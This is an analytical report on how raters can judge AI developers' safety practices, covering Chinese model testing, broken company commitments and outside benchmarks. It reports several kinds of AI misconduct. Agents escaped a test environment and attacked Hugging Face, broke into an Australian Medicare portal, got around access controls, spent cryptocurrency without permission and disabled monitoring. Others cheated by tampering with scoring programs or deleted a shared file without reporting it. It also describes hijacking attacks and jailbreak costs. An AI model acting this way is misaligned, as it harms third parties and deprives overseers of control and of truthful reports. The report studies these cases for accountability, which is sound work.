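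CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce it, but did not name the model. It did name DeepSeek's R1, which it tested with the financial technology company Ant Group. They found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk".

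These tests show that Chinese institutions know more about the models than the public does, but not that the developers tested anything themselves. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI publish the weights of many of their models, so CAICT could have run its assessment without their help.

The results are also fairly bad, with 11 of the 15 models rated medium-risk or high-risk. If the three companies had been doing careful but unpublished work on the risks of coding models, CAICT should have found fewer problems. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports a similar result from a major state-affiliated think tank, which found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The newsletter's description of the think tank fits CAICT, so a rater shouldn't assume the two findings are independent.

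CAICT planned to publicise the results of its 2026 tests. According to ChinAI, the tests fall into five categories and cover AI smartphones, agents and coding models. CAICT invited companies to register for the tests in June and July and said it would issue certificates afterwards. Raters could check these certificates, but companies that expect to do badly may not register. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false information that a model presents as fact).

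### New disclosures in late 2026

Several Chinese companies took visible steps on severe risks in the autumn of 2026, most of which came too late to be included in SemiAnalysis's count. When Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November, it promised to release system cards within days. The resulting card is 81 pages long and includes independent evaluations of severe risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company.

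*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4, so that the model would be less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Without the announcement, outsiders could have seen that Hy4 was weak at hacking, but would have had trouble recognising this as a deliberate safety measure.

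Thorbecke lists other examples. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before gradually releasing its weights. Alibaba introduced new guardrails for its flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Alibaba may have kept that version closed for commercial reasons. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues, that the company's reasons for closing certain models were neither technical nor political.

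ByteDance's research team, Seed, plans a department for alignment and preparedness that will cover biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks and work with outside evaluators. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that Seed will be the first frontier AI laboratory in China with such a department. This seems to conflict with the assessment of the Future of Life Institute's experts, who credited Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with dedicated safety teams. Perhaps a team inside another department doesn't count as a department, or the existing teams work on other risks.

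These companies may have started the work in 2026, or they may have only started publishing work they already did. Tencent can't have produced all of an 81-page system card in the few days after launch, so it must have done some of the testing before outsiders could see any of it. A rater can infer little from this about Tencent's earlier models. ByteDance's internal email refers to *continuing* to invest in safety assessments and protective measures, which suggests that it already had some. But a company that is only now setting up a department for biological and nuclear risks probably didn't have a large unpublished programme on them.

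### Evidence that companies don't do the work

SemiAnalysis argues that a Chinese laboratory can meet every rule that applies to it without running any dangerous-capability evaluations. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, similarly said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". Such reporting can't help much if laboratories haven't looked for dangers to report.

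A company might still run the tests voluntarily, as American developers did before SB 53. Graylin asked about this at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He concluded that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own, and that developers find the existing rules burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Chemical, biological, nuclear and similar misuse received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

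These were informal conversations with people Graylin doesn't name, so they can't support an estimate of how many companies run a given test. The account is more credible than a flattering one would be, because people don't usually volunteer that their industry does the minimum. But several of the people Graylin spoke to used the admission to argue that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for testing, and that Washington would relax the restrictions if it cared about safety. Limited computing power may well reduce testing, but a laboratory with enough to train a frontier model has enough for at least a basic set of dangerous-capability evaluations.

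Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, describes a more favourable impression in his contribution to Graylin and colleagues. He sees a growing network of Chinese evaluators, led on the technical side by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a system for testing models on hundreds of benchmarks. It has also begun to treat safety as an engineering problem that requires testing throughout a model's development.

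The two accounts are compatible because Triolo mostly describes institutes and Graylin mostly describes companies. Chinese companies could fail to evaluate their own models even if the country's institutes have excellent evaluators. Triolo also found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve those models.

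Safety research shows a similar division. Concordia AI, which published its *State of AI Safety in China* report for 2026 in July, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. But the groups writing them are concentrated in universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A rater shouldn't credit DeepSeek or Alibaba for a university's safety paper unless the company uses the results.

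Attitudes to loss of control may be changing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it, which would help explain why they spend little on the risk of losing control. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and its co-founder Tang Jie has argued that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation on safety.

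### How much of the gap is unpublished work?

The answer depends on the risk, so a single correction for Chinese companies would be wrong for most of them. The table covers up to summer 2026 and doesn't include the latest disclosures.

| Risk | Signs of unpublished work | Signs of absent work | Likely explanation of the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful or banned content** | The law requires tests of public services | Few | Almost entirely unpublished work |
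| **Cyberattacks** | One report about DeepSeek | Outside tests found weak safeguards | Some unpublished testing, but few unpublished safeguards |
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Very few | No binding rule, and thin attention from companies | Mostly absent work |
| **Loss of control** | One report about DeepSeek | No binding rule, and low priority for companies | Mostly absent work |

The judgement about content is the most secure, because it rests on legal requirements rather than on what companies choose to publish. Giving a large Chinese chatbot provider zero for content testing is therefore almost always wrong. Full marks would also be wrong, because the required tests mix safety with censorship and a model can pass while giving unacceptable answers to one question in ten.

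Cyber risk is the hardest to judge. If the anonymous source was right about DeepSeek, at least one of the nine large developers (11%) had tested for it by 2025. The true share could be several times higher. Moonshot and Tencent have since tried to limit their models' cyber abilities, which would have been difficult without measuring them. Safeguards are easier to judge because outsiders can test them directly in open-weight models. If outsiders have downloaded a model and found it easy to misuse, the model can't have strong unpublished safeguards, although the company's own service might.

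Low scores for earlier Chinese models on biological weapons and loss of control were probably close to the truth, even though the raters were partly guessing. The evidence that companies were not working on these risks comes mainly from conversations and gaps in the law, and one well-documented internal programme would be enough to change that conclusion for the company concerned. The evidence is also going out of date. In early 2026 a rater could reasonably have assumed that Tencent had done nothing on biological risks, but that assumption would have been wrong by November.

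## When published commitments and conduct differ

A rating can also be too high because a company publishes a promise and doesn't keep it. The documented cases vary in seriousness, and most involve American developers, which publish the most. Some companies broke a promise that was still in force, while others openly changed one before it could bind them. In a few cases, a company broke no specific promise but behaved worse than its documents suggested.

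### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements.

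OpenAI discouraged former staff from speaking before it had published a whistleblowing policy, so it did not violate one. But former staff are among the few people who can tell outsiders whether a company follows its own safety documents, so discouraging them made everything else OpenAI published harder to check.

OpenAI later published its policy, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave this as one reason for ranking the company second. The institute also noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed the restrictive clauses. None of the other six companies had published a full policy, so outsiders couldn't tell whether their terms were better.

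### Late and missing system cards

In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card and published one about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and didn't need one.

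Both replies depend on which releases count as significant, which the companies decided for themselves. Outsiders could see that the documents were missing, but not whether the tests had been done. If Google finished testing before launch, as it said, a rater should deduct points only for disclosure, not for practice.

These omissions made news partly because the companies had promised to publish. Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results, but a company that never promised a system card breaks no commitment by publishing one late or not at all.

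### An alleged breach of California's law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, with different safeguards for each. Between June and September, it released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra. None of their system cards mentions a tier.

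OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because OpenAI published an assessment that put Astra in its highest risk category. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't cover it.

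OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If so, it would have kept its promise to assess the models, but it might still have broken the law's separate requirement to publish a summary of its assessment. Someone with access to the company's records could check whether it assigned the tiers. So far, a campaign group has alleged a breach, but no court or regulator has found one.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and then have to follow them. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, he would have had much less to complain about. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. SaferAI's rating rewards firmer wording, but a fine is a much bigger threat than a lower score.

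### Pause pledges

Some early safety frameworks committed companies to pausing development if a model approached a danger threshold. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or dropped these pledges by mid-2026. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but now says only that it would consider pausing, depending partly on their behaviour. OpenAI's updated framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments and that Meta had backtracked.

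The companies revised these promises publicly, so readers could find the changes without a leak by comparing the old and new frameworks. This matters for judging a company's honesty, because a developer that secretly carries on after passing a danger threshold has deceived the people who relied on its pledge, while one that announces a weaker pledge has at least told them to stop relying on the old one.

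The argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had. Neither offered to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause. The institute's reviewers thought such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, since each company can point to the others as its reason for continuing.

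Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers may therefore judge the changes more harshly than average, but anyone can check the new wording. Even a sincere pledge is weak evidence of what a company will do if the company can rewrite it before it becomes inconvenient. The same four companies also once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

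Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B-. DeepSeek, which had no framework and so no pause pledge, got an F. On this point, at least, the institute ranked a company that retreated from a promise above one that never made it.

### Agents that escaped OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI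 learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint's heading cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the case may not settle the Midas Project's accusation. However, the California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

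An earlier escape took much longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

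| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| **12 August** | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| **11 September** | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| **15 September** | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
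| **About 19 September** | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The delay had several causes. OpenAI's monitoring apparently missed the breach for up to 54 days. The company then failed to disclose it to Services Australia for at least 29 days. When it did, it sent the news to an inbox for tips from the public, and the government took another nine days to pass it up to the prime minister's office.

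Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026)). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it "should have handled" its response better. The company said the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Albanese then described the company as constructive and open since the breach became public. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

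The breach seems inconsistent with assurances about secure testing, but it is harder to show that the slow notification broke a promise. OpenAI has said that in 2025 it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body, even about a model that posed an unacceptable risk. California's law and the EU's code both set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but it is unclear whether either covers a breach like this one.

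### OpenAI's voluntary incident reports

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a public page describing cases in which its agents had misbehaved. It added six cases in September, the first disclosed under a new framework (Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page listed 19 (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The cases include agents that got around access controls and one that spent cryptocurrency without permission.

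The reports contain details that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In one case, an agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical, then went ahead. OpenAI also admitted that an automated grader, a model that marks other models' work, had not consistently treated the agent's behaviour as a problem. Training can reinforce whatever the grader accepts. A month earlier, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had suggested that graders might have rewarded cheating in this way in the period before the Hugging Face attack.

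Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Its agents may have behaved worse in May and June, or OpenAI may have searched that period more thoroughly. OpenAI also later cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, which may have prevented some incidents. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

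The list also appears to be incomplete. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the two counts use the same definition, the public had seen fewer than a quarter of the cases, but the definitions may differ, and the larger figure came a month later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and redacted messages.

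### Why open companies have more scandals

Ranking companies by the number of cases like these can be misleading, because a broken promise becomes public only if the company made the promise and somebody exposed the breach.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific promises** | 20 | 4 |
| **Promises broken** | 2 | 2 |
| **Chance that each breach becomes public** | 50% | 10% |
| **Expected number of public cases** | 1 | 0.2 |

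Company A keeps 90% of its promises and Company B keeps half, but Company A can expect five times as many scandals.

Incident counts have the same flaw, as they did in the hospitals where better-led units recorded more medication errors. At the start of July 2026, most of OpenAI's 19 cases had already happened, but its disclosure page did not exist. By mid-October the public count had reached 19, mainly because OpenAI had searched its records and published what it found. A rater who compared the two dates would have concluded that safety had fallen sharply, although the main change was in what outsiders knew. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning, so it may find more incidents next year even if its agents behave better.

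A developer with no published incidents may have had none, not looked for them, or not disclosed them. Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much activity each company reviewed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of what it called "billions" of agent runs. If the 80 cases came from two billion runs, the rate would be one in 25 million. A low rate wouldn't make the Hugging Face attack less serious, but a rater would need a comparable rate from another developer before deciding which had the worse record.

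One indicator in the AI Safety Index rewards companies for reporting serious incidents, while another, added in 2026, assesses their record of publicly reported incidents and how they responded. Reporting an incident could therefore raise a company's grade for information sharing and lower its grade for current harms. The 2026 edition came too early to cover OpenAI's reports.

The institute criticised OpenAI for a practice the company had volunteered. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and it said that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate internal risks earlier. This was sound advice, but the other companies avoided similar criticism by answering the question less fully.

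Courts can also penalize companies for disclosure. Boone reports that Bonta's case against OpenAI cites the company's disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring, and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Other companies' lawyers will probably notice. But OpenAI's openness is not the only reason for its legal trouble, since Hugging Face discovered the July attack and would have known about it whatever OpenAI published.

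What the public learns about a company's conduct also depends on where the company operates. Details of the Medicare breach became public because an Australian senator requested documents and the government had to respond. In the United States, prosecutors can issue subpoenas, campaigners can sue, and journalists can publish what former staff tell them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It cites incidents involving Anthropic's models too, which supports OpenAI's point that the problem is not unique to it. No Chinese or European developer is a defendant, but this is weak evidence about how their agents behave, because a California court is an obvious place to sue American companies.

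Some gaps between commitments and conduct can be seen even at companies that publish less. In mid-2026 it was publicly visible that Z.ai and Mistral still hadn't published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. The institute's reviewers also found that Alibaba's treatment of a whistleblower was inconsistent with its policy, and made the same criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The bias is greatest for conduct that leaves no public trace, such as an ignored internal rule or an agent's escape that nobody outside the company notices.

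A fairer measure would be the share of a company's checkable promises that it kept, with openly revised promises counted separately. For incidents, the most useful facts are how serious they were, how long the company took to notice, and how soon it told the people affected. It also matters who found the problem, because OpenAI deserves more credit for reporting an escape nobody else would have discovered than for confirming one the victim had already reported.

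## Tests of released models by outsiders

Outsiders can also test a company's models, even if the company publishes nothing. A tester gives a model tasks or requests, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and grades what it does. The tester chooses the tests and reports the results, so the findings don't depend on the developer's account.

Outsiders can test open-weight models more easily than closed ones. A closed model runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can see testers' requests, change the model between tests or suspend their account. Anyone can run a fixed copy of an open-weight model on their own machines, and another team can repeat the test later on the same copy.

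Some tests of closed models also need the developer's help. For example, filters would block a test of how good a model is at hacking, and only the developer can switch them off.

### The US government's test of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. About three weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It checked its setup by reproducing two of the benchmark scores that Z.ai had published.

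Z.ai had reported no results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking. In a hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user.

| Topic | Z.ai's published results | CAISI's findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking ability** | None | Probably the strongest of any open-weight model at release, and similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February |
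| **Resistance to hijacking** | None | No publicly known attack succeeded |
| **Refusing to help with cyberattacks** | None | Refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved building working exploits |
| **Refusing sensitive biology questions** | None | Answered more of them than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models |

Z.ai's omissions therefore included strengths as well as weaknesses. GLM-5.2 also withstood more rounds of automated hijacking attempts than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. By the unravelling argument, Z.ai should have advertised this result. Perhaps it never ran the test, or thought customers wouldn't care. A rater who treated each omission as a failure would have been wrong about hijacking and roughly right about biology.

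CAISI also corrected Z.ai's published claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark whose tasks aren't public. GLM-5.2's score was 86% of Opus 4.8's on a well-known public benchmark, but only 69% of Opus 4.8's on the private one. The private tasks may be harder, but a model can also do well on public tasks because they were in its training data. Private tests could also expose exaggerated safety claims.

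The comparison of safeguards is uneven because the closed American models ran with the filters that ordinary users encounter, while the Chinese models ran without any added filters, as they would for someone who had downloaded them. Z.ai's own service might do better, since DeepSeek's filter cut unsafe answers on its service by about two-thirds.

A person who wants help with a weapon can avoid Z.ai's filtered service by downloading GLM-5.2. They can also alter the weights so that the model stops refusing, which is why CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. The test is a fair guide to the danger of releasing the weights, but it may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's own service.

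An American agency has a motive to be hard on a Chinese competitor. That makes its favourable findings about hijacking more credible and gives others a reason to repeat the unfavourable ones. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the public tests, because the weights are still available.

### Putting many models through the same tests

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform was the first in China to track catastrophic risks across many models. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, assessed 15 developers from several countries in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scored capability and safety separately, which helps distinguish a model with good safeguards from one too weak to be dangerous.

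OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. The scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose and then fell in three of the areas. xAI's rose sharply for loss of control, as did Tencent's for biological risks. The same two companies therefore led in both a Chinese organisation's assessment based on test results and the Future of Life Institute panel's assessment, which makes it harder to attribute their lead to Western graders' preferences in documents. Some Western influence remains, though, because several of the benchmarks came from American researchers.

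Concordia AI also found that open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones, except on biological risks. Safeguards against these risks were generally poor. On one benchmark of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80%, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results reflect the companies' past records better than their current products.

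The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. It keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

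The cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It has published results for 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
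| **Claude Opus 5** | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true cheating rate may be no lower than Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between Astra and Grok is far too large to be due to chance.

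The ranking also changes with the hazard tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions, the kind of attack that CAISI used on GLM-5.2. A rater who used one benchmark to measure overall safety would rank Google near the top or well below it, depending on the benchmark.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it tests. It pays for the public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which matters because OpenAI's models did best in the tests for cheating. The company publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can check its calculations, but they can't rerun the tests because the questions are private.

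On the day the tracker appeared, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its own safety index. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. The index therefore includes harmless requests on the same subjects. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

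If refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of a weighted average and answering harmless ones for one-third, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score about 92. The weighting matters because a developer can raise a model's refusal rate by making the model less useful.

Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations into an index, including one it wrote to test whether common tricks can get round a model's refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everybody condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer on those is a matter of judgement. This makes it better suited to international comparison than a test that includes political content. But industry partners helped choose the harms, and Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build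 AI models, helped write the accompanying list of risks.

The index has the same imbalance as the GLM-5.2 assessment. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without filters, to imitate what a determined person would do. A Chinese developer's lower score could therefore reflect its decision to publish weights more than any difference in how it trained the model.

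### Two silent companies can have very different models

One way around this problem is to compare open-weight models only with each other. Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in December 2026. It took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations between users and AI systems and gave them to 15 open-weight models running as agents on computers without internet access. The requests covered cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model received each request five times, for about 55,000 runs in all, and other models judged whether it had actually helped.

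The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test. Inkling 2 Small, by the American company Thinking Machines, had the best result at 3.6%. Chinese models came second and last, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complying in 8.4% of runs and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

Moonshot and MiniMax are among nine Chinese companies that together published safety results for only 3.6% of their releases. A single correction for unpublished work, applied to all Chinese companies, would treat the two alike, but one company's model complied with dangerous requests five times as often as the other's. Part of the gap may reflect differences in ability, since Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking skills. A model that tries to help and fails would look safe to a judge who counts only useful help as compliance.

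Arena's repeated runs also show that testers have to repeat requests to work out what a persistent attacker would achieve. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five runs for 68.3% of requests. If its chance of complying had been the same for every request, the figure would have been about 95%. It must therefore refuse some requests nearly every time and often accept others.

Agents that began by using a tool went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after it had taken some action. A test based only on the final message would have counted those cases as successes.

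In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation, worked out how much an attacker would have to spend to get four closed American models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), breaking the safeguards on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to break them.

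OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just received identical grades from the Future of Life Institute for risk assessment (C+), current harms (C) and information sharing (B-). The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it may not have graded the same models. Still, its panel read a large amount of evidence about both companies without identifying a difference that an attacker with $300 would have noticed, possibly because the difference was not yet visible.

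### Do companies that disclose more have safer models?

If companies that disclose more also did better in outsiders' tests, a rater could use disclosure as a rough substitute for testing. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index allows a crude check because it grades information sharing separately from current harms, and much of the evidence for the current harms grade comes from outsiders' tests.

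| Company | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | B+ | B- |
| **OpenAI** | B- | C |
| **Google DeepMind** | B- | C |
| **Meta** | D+ | D- |
| **Z.ai** | D | C- |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D | C- |
| **xAI** | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | D- | D- |
| **Mistral** | D- | F |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and -1 when they are opposite. If tied companies each get the average of their ranks, the correlation across all nine is 0.82. This high correlation seems to suggest that companies that share more information also have safer models.

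Most of the agreement comes from the top three companies, which beat every other company on both information sharing and current harms. Among the remaining six, the correlation is only 0.32. Of the 15 pairs those six form, the same company does better on both measures in six pairs, a different company does better on each measure in three, and the other six pairs are tied on at least one measure. Meta has the best grade of the six for information sharing, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both beat it on current harms. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI all got a D for information sharing, but for current harms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- and xAI got an F.

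Disclosure separates the leaders from the other companies but is little help in ranking the others. It is the poorest guide for the companies whose positions in the index are least certain.

The second correlation is very imprecise. Leaving out Mistral reduces it to 0, and leaving out xAI raises it to 0.47. With six companies, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. It would also tend to fall even if disclosure were equally informative throughout, because the six companies' grades are closer together and small errors can more easily change their order. The institute also rounded the averages to letter grades, so two companies with a D may have had different averages.

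The correlations could also be too high, because the same seven experts graded both domains and may be prone to the halo effect that Berg and colleagues found among ESG raters.

The current-harms domain also measures things other than how models behave. Only four of its nine indicators are benchmarks. The others cover watermarking, user privacy, military use, serious incidents, and protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. That protection is very hard to provide for an open-weight model. Meta's D- could therefore be due to its conduct or its decision to release open weights rather than to poor test results. A better comparison would use only the benchmark scores and include more companies.

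### One company can release very different models

Gray Swan tested 20 models and found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Those two rates span almost the whole range of results. Google has one safety framework for both models, so a rating of the framework can't reflect the difference between them.

A rater who wants a single score for Google has to decide how to combine the two models' results. With only these two models in use, agents would cheat in 19% of runs if Neon handled four-fifths of the work and in 52% if Flash did. Google knows how much people use each model, but outsiders generally don't. The Future of Life Institute looks at flagship models when it grades risk assessment, which makes sense for the most severe dangers but leaves out the cheaper models that companies may deploy in large numbers.

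Models also change quickly. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A rating published twice a year may describe a model that customers have stopped using. Testers could address both problems by reporting a company's best and worst current models alongside any average, with the date of each test.

### From a model's behaviour to its maker's practice

A good test result doesn't show how the developer got it. GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking because Z.ai worked on the problem for months, or because the model learned to do so from its training data without anyone at Z.ai intending it. A developer that trains its model on a safer model's answers could copy many of that model's refusals without ever assessing a risk itself.

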